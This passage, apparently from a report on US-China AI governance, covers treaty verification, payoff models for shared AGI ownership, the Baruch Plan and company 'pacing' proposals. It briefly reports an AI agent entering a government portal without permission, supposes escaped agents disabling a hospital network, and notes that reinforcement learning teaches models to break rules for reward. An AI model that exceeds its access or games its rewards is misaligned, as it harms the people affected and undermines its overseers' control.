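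Informers can expose projects that instruments miss. A secret data center needs electricians and cooling engineers as well as researchers. If 200 people knew about one, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87%. With ten people it would be about 10%, so relying on informers works better against large training projects than against a few people looking for a better algorithm. The odds also depend on what happens to informers. The draft treaty would offer them and their families asylum, but a Chinese engineer would still have to get out of China to use it.

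| Method | Is it ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and sales records | Yes | Smuggled chips |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Yes, for large sites | Small sites |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Yes, if the host agrees | They don't show what a chip is computing |
| Slow cables between chips | Probably, with 2025 training methods | Training that needs less communication |
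| Network taps and rerun samples | Pilots only | False alarms and traffic that avoids the taps |
| Chips that report their location or use | Weak versions in months, secure ones in years | Tampering by a government |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Small teams and fear of punishment |

The AI Futures Project expects Plan A's monitoring equipment to take one or two years. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as behind schedule or not started. He also rejects the claim that such a deal needs no trust, because each country would still have to trust the first count of chips, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. He seems right on both points, although an early agreement could use the methods that already work and cover only large sites.

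### Uranium and germs

Nuclear arms control offers the most encouraging precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors weigh trucks leaving each other's former missile factories and x-ray some of them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's tools might apply to AI.

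The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows the risk of banning an entire class of weapons without creating an inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons program, partly under the cover of civilian research institutes. Even a small laboratory that makes vaccines can also produce biological weapons.

The draft treaty's rules on chips have much better precedents than its rules on research. AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that only a few factories can make them and large quantities are hard to hide. Developing algorithms is more like working with germs, since a small team can do it and the same work has peaceful uses. As a precedent for the research rules, Scher and colleagues point to an international center, founded in 1994, that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Offering researchers other work seems more promising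 than relying on prison sentences, especially as the treaty would put many of them out of a job.

The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement on the same principle would begin with what inspectors can verify, covering the largest clusters of AI chips first and leaving 16-chip clusters for later.

Good verification isn't enough to keep countries in a treaty. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, over Ukraine in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that inspections can't give either country a reason to stay in once leaders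 change or the balance of power shifts.

### The case against an agreement

The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that China would have no reason to try one. A reader replied on the group's blog that China would come out ahead anyway because the deal would slow the United States, but it would slow China's legal projects too. If the United States caught China cheating, the race would resume with the United States far ahead in chips. China also has a reason to keep the deal, since a shared limit would let it catch up with the United States. That makes the deal harder to sell in Washington, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead.

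A hidden project with few chips might still overtake everyone else by finding a new algorithm. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* offers the reply that designs that work far better with far less computation have been rare, even though researchers have spent years trying to imitate the brain. That record is less reassuring for a future in which AI, rather than human researchers, does much of the searching.

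Critics also worry about the power an agreement would give to whoever enforces it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip controls to the rules for controlled drugs, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. The comparison works well for chips, since hardly any private individual owns 16 H100s, but badly for research limits, under which officials would track scientists' jobs and decide what they may teach. The draft treaty would also give two governments control over everyone else's access to advanced AI. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply is strong only if superintelligence is near.

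Delay is also harmful, because people will die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. One reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that AlphaFold, the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, would exist if governments had slowed AI development a decade ago. The draft treaty allows exceptions for medical AI, but AlphaFold drew on methods from general AI research, some of which the treaty would restrict. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers." In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that the world economy could double every year even during Plan A's slowdown.

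That forecast assumes that AI is about to become extraordinarily powerful. If it isn't, a ceiling set well above today's models would rarely restrict anyone, and the main burden would be the inspections. But a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would immediately stop every frontier developer from training its next model, whether or not that model was dangerous.

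## Joint projects and shared ownership of AGI

A treaty that limits AI development leaves the reward for winning the race as large as before, so each side can still gain by cheating. Shared ownership would make that reward smaller. If the country that came second still got a large share of the benefits, both would have less reason to take risks to win.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much sharing this would take. In that example, winning is worth 100, losing is worth 10 and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the states agree beforehand that the winner will hand over part of its prize.

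| A's average payoff | No sharing (100 and 10) | Winner hands over 35 (65 and 45) | Equal shares (55 and 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | 90 | 58.5 | 49.5 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| A holds back, B races | 9 | 40.5 | 49.5 |

If the winner must give the loser more than a third of its prize, A no longer wants to race when B holds back. But if the winner hands over 35, A must still be 86% sure that B will hold back before doing so itself. With equal shares, A never gains by racing. The loser's extra payoff must come out of the winner's prize, because if an outside fund raised the loser's payoff to 45 and the winner kept its 100, A would still get 90 by racing alone.

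*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a prize equal to half of everything they will be worth if they survive. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. If the prize is only a quarter of the total, the companies slow down and the risk falls to 49%. If speed has no effect on who gets the prize, the risk falls to 12%, but a common speed limit would lower it to 6%. The difference remains because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. Gan finds that sharing all research immediately would remove this problem too, since nobody could get ahead and each company would bear the full danger of its own work. This supports a joint project over a promise only to share profits.

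### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not stop countries from building atomic bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

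Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN on June 14. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed giving the Authority the sole right to study atomic explosives and the power to license less dangerous work. If inspectors found a dangerous plant run by anyone else, they would not have to work out what it was for, because the plant itself would be illegal. A joint AGI project with a legal monopoly would have the same advantage, because any other large training run would be a violation. Baruch also wanted violators punished swiftly, with no member of the Security Council able to veto the punishment. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the controls were working.

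Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Every country would give up atomic weapons first and destroy its stocks within three months. He also refused to give up the veto, complaining that Baruch's terms undermined "the principle of unanimity of the five great powers" (Columbia Journalism School, *1946*). The Soviet Union had reason to worry about majority votes, since most UN members were closer to Washington, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the veto to have had almost no strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power was war.

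The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, so the Soviets would have revealed secrets before the Americans gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto," since the United States could have taken the information, abandoned the plan and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism, saying that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

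Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made this approval meaningless. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

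Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb program in August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a fair exchange would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equally strong. The United States and China are closer to equal in AI, with models only months apart. But the US government owned the bombs it offered to give up in 1946, whereas private companies own today's AI models. And a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

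### An international laboratory

Proposals for AGI differ in how much control they share along with the benefits.

| | Laboratory like CERN | Consortium like Intelsat | Open global investment | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | Member governments | Governments, in proportion to their stakes | Shareholders, some with far more votes than others | Only the company's own shareholders |
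| Who holds the weights? | The laboratory | Founding members, each with an encrypted part | The company | The company |
| Who can be shut out? | Countries that don't join | Countries that train frontier models on their own | Foreign customers, if the host bans exports | Anyone, since the clause shares money and not access |
| What stops the host government from taking over? | The founding treaty | Split weights and kill switches | Influential investors and assets abroad | Nothing |

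The member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, fund it jointly and have one vote each on its governing council. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, which an AGI laboratory could hardly do. Nick Bostrom doubts that an AGI laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could keep spies from taking its models. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he also questions whether it could keep up with private companies.

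A new joint laboratory would be one more competitor in the race unless its members also banned other frontier projects. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers ending a halt on development by starting a global project, while keeping restrictions on everyone outside it. If the halt could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

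### A consortium with weighted votes

Intelsat, a consortium of governments, built the first worldwide satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built one alone but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in poorer countries. In 1964 the United States signed a temporary agreement with a small group of allies. Votes depended on international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the vote, and a limit on new members' votes kept the American share from falling below 50.5%.

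Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American ones. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them. In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 a new agreement capped its share at 40%. By then Intelsat covered the globe. A Soviet rival founded in 1971 stayed small.

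Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note, adapts this design. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models on their own, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

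The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing the values it is trained to follow would take two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block such a decision. The two-thirds vote might restrain the United States less than it appears to, because companies could buy equity but not votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the American 52% would become about 68% of the votes, enough to pass the vote alone, and the founders' consent would be the only remaining check.

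To prevent an American takeover, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. But a model has to be unlocked to run, so American forces could still try to seize a working copy from a data center in the United States. And if each founder could use a kill switch independently, a country as small as New Zealand could stop the whole project. Bostrom describes a safer kind of switch, in which data centers run only while enough governments keep sending coded messages of approval.

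China could join later, but not as a founder. If it stayed out and obeyed the rules, it would get about 1% of the equity, given its share of the world's population. If it joined and bought all the equity available to it, it would have about 24%. It would also get access to models and a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. Still, the offer looks small for a country with a good chance of building AGI itself. In the payoff table, which uses invented numbers, restraint became stable only when the loser got about 39% of the total. Forethought also wants the project to train models with perhaps three to ten times the resources anyone would otherwise use, which could easily alarm Beijing.

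### Letting rivals buy shares

Bostrom instead proposes leaving AGI with companies and letting investors everywhere, including rival governments, buy shares in them. Private companies would raise the money, so governments wouldn't have to negotiate a treaty first. He leaves open whether there should be one such company or several.

In his example, any one country can own up to 20% of the company. Every share earns the same profit, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone can buy Class A shares, while Class B and C shares might be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Founders might receive Class C shares.

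Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration, but they show how little control investors might get. If 90% of the shares are Class A, 9% Class B and 1% Class C, the Class C owners have about 85% of the votes. A rival state that bought a fifth of the company in Class A shares would receive a fifth of the profits but less than 2% of the votes.

The host government would keep its power to regulate the company or stop it from releasing a model. To discourage the government from seizing it, the company could keep some data centers and intellectual property abroad, and governments could sign treaties protecting investors. Bostrom especially emphasizes ownership by political and business elites, who would lose money if the government took the company. They would also lose money from a costly safety rule, as Washington would if it owned part of OpenAI.

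Owning shares doesn't guarantee access to the product. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreign shareholder would have lost access like any other foreigner. Bostrom accepts that fear of such restrictions would lead China to continue its own projects even if it had invested heavily in American ones. He argues that China would have even more reason to do so if the United States nationalized AGI, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. That is a good argument against nationalization, but it implies that open investment would only slightly slow a race between states.

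### Promising to share a windfall

Under a windfall clause, companies keep their separate projects but promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, companies pledge a share τ of the prize, and money given away loses a fraction *d* of its value to them. The enmity between them then falls from *e* to *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*), so losing to a rival matters less.

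With maximum enmity and a leader 0.3 ahead, the original model gave a 70% chance of disaster. If money given away is worth 80% as much to the companies as money they keep, a pledge of half the prize lowers the risk to 46%, and a pledge of three quarters removes it. With the larger pledge, the leader's average payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.85 despite the donation, because its AI no longer risks a disaster. The follower's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.6.

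No company would want to make this promise alone, so Bova and colleagues suggest that it take effect only if every competitor signs. They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. Enforcing the promise after someone wins would be harder, because the winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Enforcement would be harder still between governments, since no court could make a superpower with AGI pay.

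Money also can't compensate for every kind of defeat. A company that loses a market may be satisfied with a share of the profits, but a state that fears conquest needs some assurance about how its rival will use the technology. Access to the winner's models would help more than money, provided the winner couldn't cut it off.

### The danger of a single project

The chief objection to a joint project is that it might replace a dangerous race with a dangerous monopoly. A merger of Western developers would raise the same problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would have first claim on the most advanced chips. It acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. A successful global project could also become powerful compared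 with any of the states that created it.

Forethought replies that members of a coalition would insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so power divided among several of them is safer than power held by one. This is persuasive if the alternative is a project run by the United States alone, but less so if the alternative is several well-regulated companies. Forethought itself lists concentration of power among its main doubts. The checks would also have to constrain the country that hosts half the data centers.

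Bostrom relies instead on a company and its government restraining each other. Several companies would provide stronger checks than one, but they would also keep racing. Whether a monopoly is worth the danger therefore depends on how abruptly AGI would change the balance of power. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers the possibility that not much happens, because bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. In that case, governments would have given up competition for little benefit.

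The plan for the Atomic Development Authority was to spread complete plants among countries, so that each would have some if the system collapsed. A joint AGI project could likewise give each founder a complete copy of the weights. That would keep the host from having a monopoly, but thieves would have more copies to steal, and any founder could leave and use its copy to race the others. Splitting the weights among the founders would avoid both problems only while they cooperated. If the partnership broke down, the country with the most chips and researchers could train a replacement first.

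## What governments and companies have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately offered to limit their own work. None of this obliges either country to slow down, and the two countries are still a long way from splitting a model's weights between them.

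Some of these items are binding, meaning someone can enforce them. Others are political statements, which a government or company can abandon without penalty, or proposals, which take effect only if others accept them. Any of them could still affect the race by making winning less valuable, making cheating riskier, or giving each side more reason to expect restraint from the other.

| Date | Item | Class | Does it give a rival a reason to hold back? |
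|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons | Political statement | Barely, since both already wanted this |
| July 2025 | China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposal | No, it mainly concerns access and influence |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start a dialogue on AI | Political statement | No |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department | Binding | No, they cover one company |
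| September 2026 | The AI dialogue and incident channel | Political statement | No, but the channel could prevent a misunderstanding |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Political statement | No, because neither side can check |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Political statement | No, because nobody has defined them |
| November 2026 | Britain's Manchester Compact | Proposal | Possibly, if it includes real outside checks |
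| November 2026 | Anthropic's training delay | Political statement | Slightly, as evidence of good faith |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's limits on capability | Proposal | Yes, if rivals join and somebody enforces them |

The only binding item is between a company and its own government, which can bring back its export controls if Anthropic breaks its word.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan,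 Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. Instead, the two governments went more than two years without official talks on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

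Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to restart talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the new dialogue first. The White House had not formally announced it when Geopolitechs published *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. The leaders signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

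Bessent led the American side when the dialogue began in mid-September. Paul Triolo had expected a first meeting to do little more than define basic terms, such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The link to trade gives the dialogue powerful sponsors on both sides, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could end it, or either side could offer concessions on AI safety in exchange for a deal on soybeans.

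Trump lowered expectations further on September 24, as Xi's state visit to Washington began. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is," and that China felt the same way (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Roytburg reported the same day that officials were discussing guardrails anyway (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

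The two governments published their results separately. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
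| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts match on everything of substance, which is some evidence that officials negotiated the wording together. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," but the Chinese text still uses "AI." The two versions probably cover the same incidents.

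CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum soon on crisis communication and prevention, according to the Chinese list of results published by Xinhua, the state news agency. The memorandum, as described there, doesn't mention AI, but it might matter as much as the AI channel if an AI accident looked like an attack.

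### What the incident channel leaves open

Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." He adds that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. Neither text covers whether Washington should tell Beijing about such an incident.

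The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, also didn't oblige either side to send a message. They added an obligation in 1971, when each promised to notify the other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States and China have so far agreed on a line like the 1963 one, with no obligation to use it. A line also helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

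If escaped American AI agents shut down a Chinese hospital network, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Beijing would want evidence, such as records of what the agents did, because a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. Those records could also reveal how capable the American system was and, as in the model of safety warnings, prompt China to speed up. Each government therefore has a reason to keep quiet about accidents that the other hasn't noticed. The channel will probably be most useful for incidents that are already visible, when the governments need to establish whether they were deliberate.

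Used that way, it could prevent a war that neither side wants. It doesn't make winning the race any less valuable.

### Shenzhen and military AI

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the next round, in Shenzhen, to cover more. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a step toward verification, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on capability until both sides agree on how to measure it.

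Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Reuters reported his account, which appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The official Chinese reports don't confirm Bessent's account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Neither this report nor Xinhua's longer one in Chinese includes anything specific about the military, although in the longer one Trump names "super intelligence," along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Xi's general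 principle is compatible with Bessent's account, and Beijing may have left the military part out. But without a shared text, neither government can hold the other to it.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The second version is much weaker, because a general could approve an operation and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Bessent didn't say what counts as a major operation, or whether a cyberattack would. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by November 28 how the agreement would work.

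The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has a better chance of lasting, even though it is no more enforceable. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each has good reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. But in conventional combat, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Whether a drone waits for approval can also depend on a software setting, which satellite images don't show.

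Bessent's position resembles the limit on lethal autonomous warfare that Anthropic wanted to keep in its Pentagon contract. The administration's positions are consistent, since the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit. But the administration rejected a contractual limit that a court could have enforced, then accepted a similar but unenforceable one in a conversation with Xi.

The evidence for an agreement on "minimum guardrails" is weaker, and the phrase is best read as Trump's description of a friendly conversation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that Trump announced an agreement in an interview with NBC. But he is quoted as saying only that he and Xi both had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails," and that "we didn't get into the definition." Xinhua doesn't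 mention guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the regional summit the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters lists tariff cuts and the tariff truce as the issues left for that meeting, but nothing on AI.

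### Whether talking helps a competitor

People in both the United States and China suspect that talk of AI safety is a trick to help the other side. Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese officials and state-backed media called similar warnings from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Amodei had given them some reason for suspicion when he argued in September that the United States should prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, though he also said that regulating frontier AI would require cooperation with China.

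On the American side, the worry is that China would use negotiations to buy time. If the United States slowed down during talks, Chinese developers, who trail by a few months, could catch up. This would be a serious objection to an agreement that was hard to verify, but it is a weak one to the talks held so far, because neither country has slowed down for them.

A Chinese critic named Chen told Asia Times nearly the opposite before the American midterm elections. He said that Washington would never compromise on what China cares about, such as access to technology, and that it wanted global AI rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. He also predicted that the American strategy of containing China would become more obvious after the elections. The new chip rules came 13 days after the vote, which fits his prediction, but the Megaspeed affair explains the timing at least as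 well.

Chip controls are the hardest problem for the dialogue. Beijing wants them eased, while Washington treats them as its main advantage and has kept them out of the bargain. According to Brookings, the two governments have yet to settle how the controls relate to the dialogue, how to treat open models, and how much access China should have to American models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the latest controls among the main threats to the improvement in relations.

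Until that changes, the most realistic hope is the narrow cooperation on the most dangerous risks that *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) describes. For example, keeping a hacking model away from terrorists helps both countries without setting either back in the race.

### Plans from Beijing and London

China also wants a permanent international body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. The proposal focuses on coordinating AI rules and helping developing countries get access to the technology, both of which poorer countries have good reason to want. But the body would also help China compete to supply AI to the rest of the world, since most of the leading models that anyone can download are Chinese. The United States would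 therefore see it partly as a way for a competitor to sell its AI, and the proposal gives neither country a reason to slow its development of frontier AI.

Britain's proposal is more relevant to the race. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

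Human oversight and beneficial uses are easy to endorse, and Xi and Bessent have both already made similar statements about human control. Disclosure and independent checks could change incentives, because a government that can see its rival's precautions has less reason to assume the worst. Britain could plausibly host this work because AISI already tests leading American models. However, a compact of principles wouldn't give AISI's testers access to a Chinese laboratory or to a model that an American company keeps private. The compact would also need the support of Trump, who had rejected global rules 11 days earlier. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain would be asking others to accept checks before writing them into a dedicated law of its own.

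### What Anthropic and OpenAI have offered

The companies call what they want "pacing," a term used since at least July, when the statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said that no accident had prompted the decision and that smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

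The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One would expect a small effect when other companies keep training and Anthropic's own researchers keep experimenting. If the only benefit were the safety gained from postponing those capabilities, the delay would hardly be worthwhile.

The delay could matter more as a signal. Restraint in a stag hunt depends on trust, and a company that gives up six weeks of training provides better evidence than one that only says it is worried. But outsiders can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway. Competitors can also use the six weeks to catch up, as in the "subversion" outcome of the moratorium model.

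OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, would apply to everyone who joined. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. A company would gain nothing by racing ahead if it couldn't use what it built. Whether the limits would work depends on who judges the safeguards, how anyone measures a model's ability, and what happens to a company that ignores the limits.

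They proposed using perplexity as the measure, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gives the ones that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain number.

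Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because it is a single number, is easy to calculate, and falls fairly predictably as developers add compute. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped to establish that pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A company could therefore estimate before training whether a model would break the limit, which it can't do for most dangerous skills.

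Kaplan is nonetheless unconvinced. On December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections:

- **It misses much of what makes models capable.** Two models may predict text equally well while only one of them can carry out a week-long programming project.
- **It is easy to game.** Companies usually want high scores, but under a limit they would want to look weak. A developer could train a model to predict ordinary text slightly worse without losing any skill that matters.
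- **It would push companies toward reinforcement learning.** In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. It can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text.

The last objection seems the most serious, because the limit could make AI more dangerous at a given level of perplexity. Reinforcement learning is also when models learn to break rules to get a reward. Inspectors could prevent some gaming by testing the model before that stage, but they would miss everything it learned afterward. Perplexity also has no natural threshold for human-level ability, since even small language models from 2020 predicted the next word better than people do. The measure might still be useful alongside tests of hacking skill and AI research ability.

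Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, and both companies would benefit from some kinds of limit. A cap set near the current frontier protects the companies already there, and a rich company can supply expensive proof of safety more easily than a new one. Voluntary limits may also persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, and Alex Bores's complaint that OpenAI had fought mandatory audits gives reason to suspect this motive. None of this shows that the limits would be bad. Letting an outsider enforce a limit that cost them money would be better evidence of the companies' sincerity, but neither proposal has been put to that test.

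Enforcement would probably need a government. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking American antitrust law unless the government permits it. A fixed cap that only American companies accepted would also not limit the frontier for long. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so a Chinese developer that kept its present pace would reach a cap set at today's frontier by about March 2027.
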